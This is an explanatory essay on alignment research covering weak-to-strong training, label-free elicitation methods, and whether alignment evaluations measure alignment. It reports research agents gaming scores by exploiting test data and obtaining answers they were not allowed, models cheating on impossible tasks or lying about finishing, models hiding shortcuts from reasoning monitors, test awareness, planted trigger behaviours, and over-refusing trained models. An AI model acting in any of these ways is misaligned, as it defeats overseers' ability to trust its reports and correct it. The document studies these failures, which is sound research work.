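If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.75. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. The PGR is unstable when the gap between teacher and ceiling is small. With a teacher at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one extra percentage point for the student adds 0.5 to the PGR. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues reported for debate training is the same kind of ratio.

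Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks covering areas such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were similar in size. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the task closest to how developers train assistants.

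A student can outdo its teacher because it may have already learned the task in pretraining. The labels then only have to indicate which task the developers want. To help the student outdo its teacher, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The added term made results slightly worse for smaller students, and no method worked on every task.

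### Which mistakes the student copies

The students did copy some of their teachers' errors. Without the confidence term, they agreed with the teacher more often than the teacher was right. A student much larger than its teacher often got better at predicting preferences early in training, then got worse as it began to fit the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about five percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels.

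Burns and colleagues also made artificial teachers whose errors were random, exactly reproducible by the student, or a mixture of the two. Students did better when the errors were harder to imitate, so random label errors did less harm than systematic ones.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the mathematics for linear learners, a class of simple models whose predictions are weighted sums of their training labels. In the simplest case:

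student's error = error with true labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

Suppose two teachers grade handwritten essays equally accurately, and the student sees only typed copies. One teacher's mistakes depend on the handwriting, which the student can't see, so most of them average out in training. The other teacher favours long essays, and the student learns to do the same. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other.

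A developer can't tell these cases apart by looking at the teachers' labels. Li and Cai construct two sets of true answers that are compatible with the same labels and the same trained students. Under one set, the student's squared error is 1 higher than its teacher's, and under the other it is 3 lower. More unlabelled data would not help. Their results don't cover training a whole language model, which isn't linear, but that is little reason to expect the problem to be easier there.

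*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about how quickly errors shrink as data grows. A well-chosen student can always improve on a poorly tuned teacher's rate if most of the teacher's error is variance, meaning that it depends on the particular examples the teacher was trained on. If most of the error is bias, which more examples wouldn't average out, the student can improve on the rate only in some settings.

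Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept only the labels the teacher was most confident about, which helped when the teacher was right about 60% of the time but not when it was right 70% to 80% of the time. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a separate network that predicts from the teacher's internal state whether a label is correct. Such a filter can remove only the kinds of mistakes it has learned to recognise.

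Developers can also train only on labels they have good reason to trust. In easy-to-hard generalization, a model trains on easy items with correct labels, and developers hope what it learns carries over to hard ones. Burns and colleagues tried this with chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. Models trained on easy puzzles did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they were no better than models without the training. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, though accuracy generally rose when the training set included harder ones.

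### Nine AI agents and two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a student from a weak teacher. The teacher and student were small open models from Alibaba, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for another five days, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings and code. Their best method reached 0.97. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

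These figures, which appear in reports as 23% and 97%, are shares of a gap between two small models, not accuracies. The comparison also favors the agents in some ways. They started with the researchers' implementations of the existing methods and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the best score is the highest of many attempts on the same test questions.

Results on other tasks are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports results from applying the two leading methods to mathematics and programming with only their settings changed. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where the human-tuned methods achieved about half that. The other had 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its teacher on programming. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that the second method relied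 heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

Anthropic also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training system, and the result improved by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. It works somewhat like Dawid and Skene's procedure, but lets the teacher's error rates vary from item to item. The trial is disappointing for that method but is little evidence about the one that scored 0.97.

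Some agents got high scores without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the test data, picked out lucky runs, or obtained information about the right answers that they weren't supposed to have. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but they caught and disqualified such entries. They recommend testing every method on entirely new data.

The agents made fast progress because every attempt could be scored against true labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later gave automated researchers ten other problems, also chosen because public benchmarks could measure them. Anthropic hopes that methods found on such measurable tasks will also help with tasks that are hard to measure, but the drop from 0.94 on mathematics to 0.47 on programming shows that transfer can be poor even between two measurable tasks.

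### No true labels, no ceiling

All three numbers in the PGR formula depend on true labels. Researchers need these labels to test the teacher, the student and the ceiling model, and to train the ceiling model. If nobody has true labels for a task, the PGR is undefined because there is no ceiling model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that true labels won't exist for tasks that people can't evaluate.

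A small share of wrong test labels distorts the PGR less, provided the errors are random. If 10% of the test labels on a yes/no task are wrong at random, true accuracies of 60%, 75% and 80% are measured as 58%, 70% and 74%. The PGR is still (70 − 58) / (74 − 58), or 0.75, because every gap shrinks by the same factor.

Systematic errors in the answer key can badly distort the measured performance gap recovered (PGR). Suppose 10% of the key's answers are wrong and follow a rule that the ceiling model learned from its training labels. The ceiling model gets all of those items wrong but matches the key on them, and it is right on 85% of the rest, so it scores 86.5% when its true accuracy is 76.5%. A student that is right on 75% of both kinds of item scores 70%, and a teacher that is right on 60% of both scores 58%. The measured PGR is therefore 0.42 when the true value is 0.91, an error that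 could lead a researcher to abandon a good method.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

If people's labels are bad enough, a developer may prefer to ignore them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, describe a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which has a model label its own training data. It searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other:

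score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

Here α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. The probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely each label is for one item, given the other items and their labels. Simple rules identify the contradictions, such as the rule that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. Without such rules, the search can give every item the same label, which makes the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

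Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the search goes step by step:

1. Give a few items, typically eight, random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, preferably one with a logical connection to an item that already has a label. The search can also return to labelled items, which allows it to correct early mistakes.
3. Give the item the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
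4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations of labels for the two items and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the overall score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. The rules require exactly one claim in each pair to be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. One set favours honesty and cheating, and another favours lying and correct code. Neither follows a clear idea, so the labels within each predict each other poorly. The other two sets are coherent and exact opposites. Both satisfy the rules, but the model's understanding of "harmless" makes the one that favours honesty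 more likely.

After the search, the model trains on the labels it has produced, or reads them as examples in its prompt. Wen and colleagues compared the results with those from outside labels, using Meta's Llama models:

| Task | Accuracy with ICM's labels | Accuracy with outside labels | Source of the outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | Benchmark |
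| Recognise common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | Benchmark |
| Choose the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% | One person per pair |
| Tell which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% | Authors' own statements |

The third row is the basis for the claim that ICM beats human supervision. The test labels for that task were majority votes of four people, so ICM predicted a group's opinion better than training on individuals' opinions did. This result doesn't show that ICM's choices were better than the group's. The last row is stronger evidence because its labels don't depend on the raters' opinions. Five people who tried the same task were right only 60% of the time.

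Wen and colleagues also trained a full assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They had a faster version of ICM label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train the assistant. A second assistant learned from a reward model trained on the company's own human labels. The two did equally well on average, though the first was better at conversation and safety and the second at mathematics and programming.

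The tie between the two assistants means that one AI judge, a reward model for Claude 4 Opus, rated them about equally. The reward model trained on 5,000 human labels agreed with RewardBench's labels more often on average than the one trained with ICM. Still, a company getting a comparable assistant without human labels for this step is impressive. People did choose the task description, "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and Wen and colleagues say that people would need to check how the model interprets it.

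### How much of the result comes from coherence?

In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues investigated why ICM works. They showed models a few examples with random labels, which demonstrate the type of question and the answer format but not which answers are right. This alone closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. Reusing the model's own answers as new examples and removing contradictions closed 83% to 100%. Matching the benchmark's labels on these tasks is therefore an undemanding test.

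The match also depended on small training sets. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, models trained on the benchmarks' labels improved by about ten percentage points, while the label-free methods mostly failed to improve or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM itself at that size. A large training set probably teaches a model things it can't learn from its own guesses.

They had trouble reproducing ICM with its published code and settings. On the task of choosing between replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search finished. They also found that the contradiction check on the misconceptions task used the true labels, because it required all wrong answers to a question to have the same label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the wrong answers include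 London, Rome and Moscow. If a model knows that London hosts a government, the check leads it to the correct label for the other wrong answers too. This makes the 90.9% in the table hard to interpret.

### A coherent set of labels can be about something else

The most basic objection to these methods is older than ICM. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for knowledge in a model's internal activity. A researcher appends "yes" and then "no" to each question and records the model's activity for both. A small classifier, known as a probe, turns each recording into a probability that the answer is true. Training lowers this penalty:

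penalty = (P(yes) − (1 − P(no)))² + min(P(yes), P(no))²

The formula uses no labels. Its first part is a consistency check that requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and its second part discourages answers near 50%.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that this condition doesn't single out knowledge. However the questions are divided into two groups, a probe can assign 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" in the first group, and the opposite in the second. Both parts of the penalty are then zero for every question, whatever the right answers are. The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested whether training would find them. They added "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then searched for probes that would tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Accuracy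 fell to 50%, and many of the probes had learned to detect the added word. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, the probes learned her opinion.

Wen and colleagues argue that ICM avoids this because its labels must also predict each other. ICM did beat CCS by a wide margin on three of their tasks. However, Alice's opinions would predict each other too, as would any widespread belief. Wen and colleagues also showed that ICM fails when the model lacks the concept the researchers want. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance. A model may also have the right concept but have a different one that is more prominent, and that failure would be harder to notice because the labels would look sensible.

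### Stronger cues, unbalanced data and questions without answers

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (February 2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests were too easy. The data usually contained equal numbers of true and false items, only questions with definite answers, and no feature more prominent than truth. Their own tests remove each of these advantages.

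They used two Llama models and compared several ways of getting true-or-false judgments from them. Some methods prompted the model with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with its own earlier answers as examples. Others trained probes, using CCS or the main direction in which the model's activity differed between "yes" and "no". To test easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. They didn't test ICM, which is slow to run, but reusing the model's own answers had given labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also didn't test weak-to-strong training.

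**Prominent cues.** The first test used pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. The researchers added a cue to one randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the cue was a professor agreeing with the answer, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than five points, and a different verb tense by less than two. The professor's agreement, the most harmful cue, was probably also the most prominent to the models, and it is the one most like a human opinion.

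The results for political statements were worse. Each statement had one label for whether it was factually correct and another for whether it leaned left or right, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than factual correctness when prompted for leaning, and nearly every method still did when prompted for correctness. A fact-checker trained on those labels would detect political leaning instead. In a similar test on news comments, most methods tended to pick out toxic comments even when prompted for sexually explicit ones.

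**Unbalanced data.** People who look for dangerous behaviour usually have many harmless examples and few harmful ones. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless imitation of malware. They measured how often each method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those examples, scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. No other method exceeded 0.75. On the mathematics data, probes did much worse when every training solution was correct but, surprisingly, no worse when every one was wrong.

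**Questions without a definite answer.** The last test mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to happen, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to right solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this with a relative confidence:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all the scores

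Political claims and mathematics solutions count equally in the total. If the two groups' scores have the same average and vary equally, relative confidence is 50%. If the political claims all get the same middling score, it is 100%. Some methods ranked a right solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time, but none had a relative confidence of 60% or more. When the two groups have the same average, a figure below 60% means the political scores varied at least two-thirds as much as the mathematics scores.

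Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain the failures in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the same work. Some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics, and reusing the model's own answers ended with every liberal answer marked correct. A probe did well when its labels explicitly placed the political claims in the middle, which shows that the models were capable of better. Canavan and colleagues concede that this mixture of questions is artificial. Indeterminate items in a real set would probably resemble the other items more closely, so they would be harder to separate by subject, but overconfidence might also be harder to spot.

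They tried two remedies. One combined label-free training with correct labels for easy items, so that the easy items would rule out irrelevant features. The other combined many different probes, in the hope that some would track the truth. Combining probes based on the main directions in the model's activity avoided the political trap but failed on the news comments. No combination was reliable across the tests. One version gave each probe a positive or negative weight depending on whether it agreed with the rest, so it has the same weakness as a panel of AI judges that share a mistake.

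The researchers could see these failures because they had kept true labels for the test items. They also used such labels to decide which end of a probe's scale meant "true", which training without labels doesn't determine. A developer who uses these methods because there are no true labels can do neither, and Canavan and colleagues warn that a failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

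### What each method assumes about the faulty labels

Suppose a developer wants a model to recognise suspicious patients from their drawings, and the available labels come from clinicians like those in the Chapmans' studies. These clinicians believed that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes. A capable student would learn this mistaken rule quickly, because it is simple and concerns something visible in every drawing. The confidence term would help only if the student already had a more accurate way to classify the patients. Weak-to-strong training would be a good choice if the clinicians' only errors were slips of attention, because the student couldn't predict those.

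Easy-to-hard generalization would train the model on patients whose condition is beyond dispute, perhaps because records and relatives confirm it. This avoids the clinicians' rule, but it assumes that the signs that identify extreme cases also identify mild ones. ICM would not use the clinicians' labels at all. It assumes that the truth is the most prominent pattern in what the model has already learned, but a model trained on decades of textbooks about drawing tests may well associate eyes with suspicion too. Its labels would then agree with the clinicians', and the developer might take this as independent confirmation.

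None of these methods handles indeterminate items by default. A student model learns whichever label the teacher happened to assign, and ICM assigns a definite label to every item. Developers have to identify indeterminate items and give them a separate label, as Canavan and colleagues did for their successful probe.

A small number of trusted labels can help a developer choose between methods. Li and Cai show that, for linear learners, the number of labels needed to decide how much to rely on each teacher depends on how many teachers there are and how far their students differ, not on the size of the student. The developer could train one model with each method and follow up a random sample of the patients on whom the models disagree. Patients on whom all the models agree can't change the ranking, but the developer would also have to follow up some of them to learn how accurate the best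 model is.

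## Whether alignment evaluations measure alignment

A developer can check clinicians' labels by following up some of the patients, but it is much harder to check whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably acts as its developers intend and doesn't pursue harmful aims of its own. Developers instead rely on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model lies under pressure, cheats on a task it can't finish or obeys a harmful request, and they use the results to decide whether to release it. These tests examine behaviour, which makes them a better starting point than showing inkblots to a chatbot. But developers still need to say what outside fact the results should predict, as critics of the Rorschach asked about its scores.

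### A criterion that nobody can safely observe

The obvious criterion for alignment is whether a model acts harmfully after release, when it has the chance to do serious damage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't safely test this directly. Developers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity, and then judge how well these proxies predict the model's behavior in real use. That judgment is itself a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, because it has no clear criteria and people have made systematic errors in it.

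Suppose a model tells the truth in 99% of conversations where a user presses it to lie, and its developer wants to know whether it would also report a fault in its safety training. One researcher may think the test is good evidence that it would, because both situations involve honesty under pressure. Another may think the model has only learned to resist pushy users. Running more conversations with pushy users won't show who is right.

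The paper examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on aligning their successors. Each round of research ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model isn't scheming, meaning strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the research agents are not scheming. They conclude that the assessment could still produce a confident but badly wrong estimate, because nobody can reliably check the judgments behind it.

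Science often recovers from poor judgment. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether", but they gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. But an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before later results reveal the mistake.

The agents' mistakes may also be harder to catch than people's. If reviewers reward research that looks right, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

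This argument is strongest for severe harm, because milder misbehaviour is easy to observe. The paper cites developers' reports that on impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished 29% of the time. Developers can check whether an evaluation predicts that kind of conduct, but they can't check in the same way whether a model that cheats less on programming tasks is also less likely to do serious damage when it has the chance.

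### The case for measuring what can be measured

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, had already made a more hopeful case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), arguing that researchers can measure progress in many areas. They can score weak-to-strong training by how much of the performance gap it recovers, and test defences against misbehaving models with automated attacks. For released models, they can use automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another rates the result. Where no measure exists, Leike suggests writing a rubric, optimizing against it and refining it until it is hard to cheat.

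He calls automated auditing very imperfect but the best alignment measure available. By that measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and he says fixed tests and users' impressions showed the same trend. He also expects people to be able to understand the work of an AI researcher about as capable as they are, so they may be able to supervise the first automated researchers.

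Leike concedes an important part of the opposing argument. His team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, and he expects present methods to work less well once people can no longer follow what models do. Some of his measures also have the limits described earlier, since researchers need true labels to calculate the performance gap recovered.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its most ambitious attempt to reduce failures that researchers can measure. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and a tendency to obey instructions hidden in documents. Teams of agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train each failure out of small open models. The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

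share closed = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a benchmark score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to a perfect score. The formula resembles performance gap recovered, but its ceiling is a perfect score, so finding the ceiling doesn't require training a model on true labels. The agents worked on three to five benchmarks for each failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is only 40%, which discourages agents from neglecting a benchmark.

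The agents succeeded by this standard. Anthropic reports that on deception they closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because they submitted more than 150 attempts while the researchers couldn't revise theirs after seeing results. More importantly, the best method for each of the ten failures also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen, although for two failures this was another part of a benchmark they had already used.

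This is good evidence that automated research can reduce known, measurable failures. It doesn't answer Bowkis and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it does. They call their evaluations only proxies for misalignment in real use, and note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can create a criterion by training a model to misbehave, then checking whether an evaluation detects the misbehavior. Psychologists do something similar, called a known-groups test, when they check a depression scale on people already in treatment for depression. This method shows whether an evaluation can detect a problem that is known to be there.

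In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained seven copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model, to have one unusual behaviour each, and trained an eighth on ordinary instructions as a control. One copy switched to French whenever a rare marker appeared. Another learned to add poisonous ingredients to fish recipes, and then also gave dangerous advice on other subjects when a prompt related to the sea.

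The aim was to get each copy to describe its own hidden behaviour. An earlier method trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, on many models with planted behaviours and then attached it to new models. Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate adapter for each model. They compared the model's internal activity on its training data with its activity on neutral prompts, and trained the adapter to maintain that difference while the model answered questions about itself. They also added a training term to keep the model describing the behaviour in English, because it might otherwise have performed the behaviour, for instance by replying in French.

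Each model was asked 100 general questions, such as whether anything was unusual about its replies, and answered each one five times. A question counted as a hit if an AI judge found the planted behaviour in at least one of the five answers. The average hit rate was 0.66 with the new method and 0.39 with the old one. These averages include the control, for which a hit meant mentioning its thorough answers. Leaving out the control hardly changes the averages.

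The new method also named a wrong behaviour in 29% of all answers, against 59% for the old method. The researchers could discount these errors because they knew which behaviours they had planted, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to work out which descriptions to believe. The experiment also had only one control, so it gives little evidence of how often either method raises a false alarm on harmless models. That rate matters a great deal when harmful models are rare.

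The old method's hit rate was 1.00 for a model that inserted French phrases into English replies and 0.00 for a model that switched to French entirely. When Kutsyk and Zieliński trained the first behaviour again with different settings, the hit rate fell to 0.10. An auditor who had tested the method only on the original model would have had far too much confidence in it.

They also tested one model at five points in its training. The hit rate was no higher than 0.08 while the model had barely learned to switch to French, and rose above 0.50 once it had mostly learned to. The training data was the same throughout, so the adapter was evidently not just repeating what was in it. This check is stronger than comparing two groups, because the measure has to rise when the behaviour does.

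### Why natural failures may be harder to detect

Known-groups tests are better at showing that an evaluation is bad than that it is good. An evaluation that misses a lie researchers planted will probably miss similar lies, but one that detects it may still miss behaviour that arose in a different way.

The behaviours in this experiment all came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of the desired replies. A natural failure may instead emerge during reinforcement learning, for example if the training rewards cheating. The new method also needs the data used to train the behaviour, which is a reasonable requirement for a company checking a model after a known round of fine-tuning. But if a bad tendency developed gradually throughout training, there may be no small set of examples to compare with neutral prompts. Even the correct reports often contained made-up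 circumstances for the misbehaviour, and a company would need to know the real ones to prevent it.

Developers also change the mix of failures by fixing the ones they find. If there are 200 possible failures, half crude and half subtle, an audit that finds 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones will find 100. After developers fix those, 10 crude failures and 90 subtle ones remain. A second audit with fresh scenarios and the same detection rates would find nine of each, or 18% of the remaining failures. The first audit's overall detection rate of 50% was accurate for the original mix, but fixing the failures it found made that mix a poor guide to the rest.

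Audits can also miss rare failures. In one part of their work, Chen and colleagues audited each model in 548 conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. If a failure occurs at random in one conversation in 10,000, an audit of that size has about a 5% chance of catching it. The same failure would occur about a thousand times a day in a service that handles ten million conversations daily. Provocative scenarios make the failure more likely to appear, but only if the auditor has some idea of what triggers it.

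### Agreement between unlike methods

When no single criterion is available, researchers can compare methods that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued that two methods of measuring the same trait should agree closely, and more closely than measurements of different traits by the same method. Otherwise the scores may reflect the method more than the trait.

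For alignment, an investigator could measure deception and sycophancy in a large group of models, using both a benchmark and an audit for each. Here are two sets of invented correlations:

| Measures compared | Encouraging result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Deception benchmark and deception audit | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Deception benchmark and sycophancy benchmark | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Deception benchmark and sycophancy audit | 0.15 | 0.55 |

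The two results look equally good in the first row alone. But in the worrying result, the deception benchmark agrees more closely with another benchmark than with the audit of deception. It also agrees with the audit of sycophancy almost as closely as with the audit of deception. All four scores might depend on something more general, such as how readily a model refuses to answer.

Chen and colleagues provide a real example of the first comparison. They audited their trained models with Petri, an open-source tool. An AI auditor invents a scenario and talks to the model, and an AI judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Petri shared no scenarios or formats with the benchmarks, and the researchers didn't use its ratings to choose methods in the main experiments. The best methods reduced the targeted behaviour in almost every audit.

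For two failures, they also audited methods from different parts of the ranking by benchmark score. Lower ratings are safer:

| Method's position in the benchmark ranking | Audit rating for deception | Audit rating for obeying hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Tenth percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

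The two measures agree well on which methods are poor and which are average. But higher benchmark scores came with little or no improvement in the audit for methods above the middle of the ranking. Further training may have taught the models more about the benchmarks than about honesty, or there may have been too few audits to detect a small improvement. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure and leave the question open. A small lead on the benchmarks therefore gives a developer little reason to choose one high-scoring method over another.

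Their work also shows why Campbell and Fiske's second comparison is necessary. When agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48, while the best attempt that passed all the checks reached 22. The higher-scoring attempt had better audit ratings on nine of the ten failures, but the researchers rejected it because the model had become too reluctant to answer harmless requests. Of the 73 attempts they rejected, 69 had this fault. Without a separate measure of needless refusals, they might have mistaken a general unwillingness to help for an improvement in nine kinds of alignment.

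Different methods can still share a weakness. Petri uses an AI model as the judge, and so do some of the benchmarks. A model might also recognise both as tests and behave better than usual, so the two would agree but both be wrong. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice evaluations, and that the resulting model was less aware of them and less misaligned. He concludes that awareness has some effect but explains much less of the recent improvement than real progress does. This is reassuring about Anthropic's models in 2025, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

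### Predicting later incidents

The most direct check on an evaluation is to record models' scores before release and compare them with how the models behave afterwards. If the models with worse deception scores later deceive more users, the scores have predictive validity for ordinary deception. To make the comparison fair, the developer would have to define an incident beforehand, and the people counting incidents shouldn't know the scores. Independent groups should then repeat the study, as Lilienfeld and colleagues demanded for Rorschach scores.

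Such a study needs a lot of data. If one model deceives users in two conversations per million and another in one per million, ten million conversations with each would produce about 20 incidents from the first and 10 from the second. That difference could still be luck. With 100 million conversations each, the counts would be about 200 and 100, which is hard to explain by chance. Large companies have enough conversations for this, but a company's privacy policy may prevent it from reading many of them.

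Incidents are also difficult to count accurately. Suppose one model deceives users clumsily 20 times and a monitor catches 18 cases. Another deceives users skilfully 60 times and the monitor catches 12. The second model would look safer in the records, although it deceived users three times as often. An evaluation that gives skilful deceivers better scores would then appear to predict incidents well, because it misses the same behaviour as the monitor.

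Developers may also retrain or withhold a model that scores badly, so its failures never appear in the records. Among the models they do release, the scores may be too similar to predict anything. As with clinical warnings, developers could avoid this by recording a new test's scores without acting on them, but only if they have other reasons to think the models are safe.

Even a successful study would mostly concern common, mild incidents, so it would support using the evaluation to predict more incidents of that kind. To treat the scores as evidence about a rare attempt to cause a disaster, a developer would need a reason to believe that both kinds of behaviour have the same cause. Deciding whether they do is the kind of judgment about relevance that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

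### When training targets the proxy

An evaluation may stop being valid once developers train a model against it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward through a shortcut without doing the task properly. This works only as long as models that take shortcuts tend to mention them.

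Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The run was small and not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

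| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words in the reasoning associated with shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggested that the problem was getting worse, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that it was more than half solved. The penalty had made the model less likely to write about shortcuts without reducing how often it took them.

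The figures also show how misleading word choice was as a measure. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model left about 11 of the original 100 unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126. The number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80, or about 10%, even though the telltale words became 61% less frequent. The model was presumably describing many of its shortcuts in more innocent terms.

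Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, and the telltale words stayed about as common as before. This suggests the penalty was the cause, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The company could detect the problem only because it had a second measure, based on the solutions, that the penalty had not corrupted in the same way.

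Anthropic's monitoring of its automated researchers depends on the same link between reasoning and behaviour. A model reviewed about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the attempts, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal them in its reasoning, but it warns that future models may not. Developers may also fail to notice that a model can control what it reveals. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its written reasoning when Google released it, but nobody knew because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

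Training against a single benchmark can invalidate it even when nobody is hiding anything. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on a single test of whether models obey hidden instructions. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but the model had learned something particular to it. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

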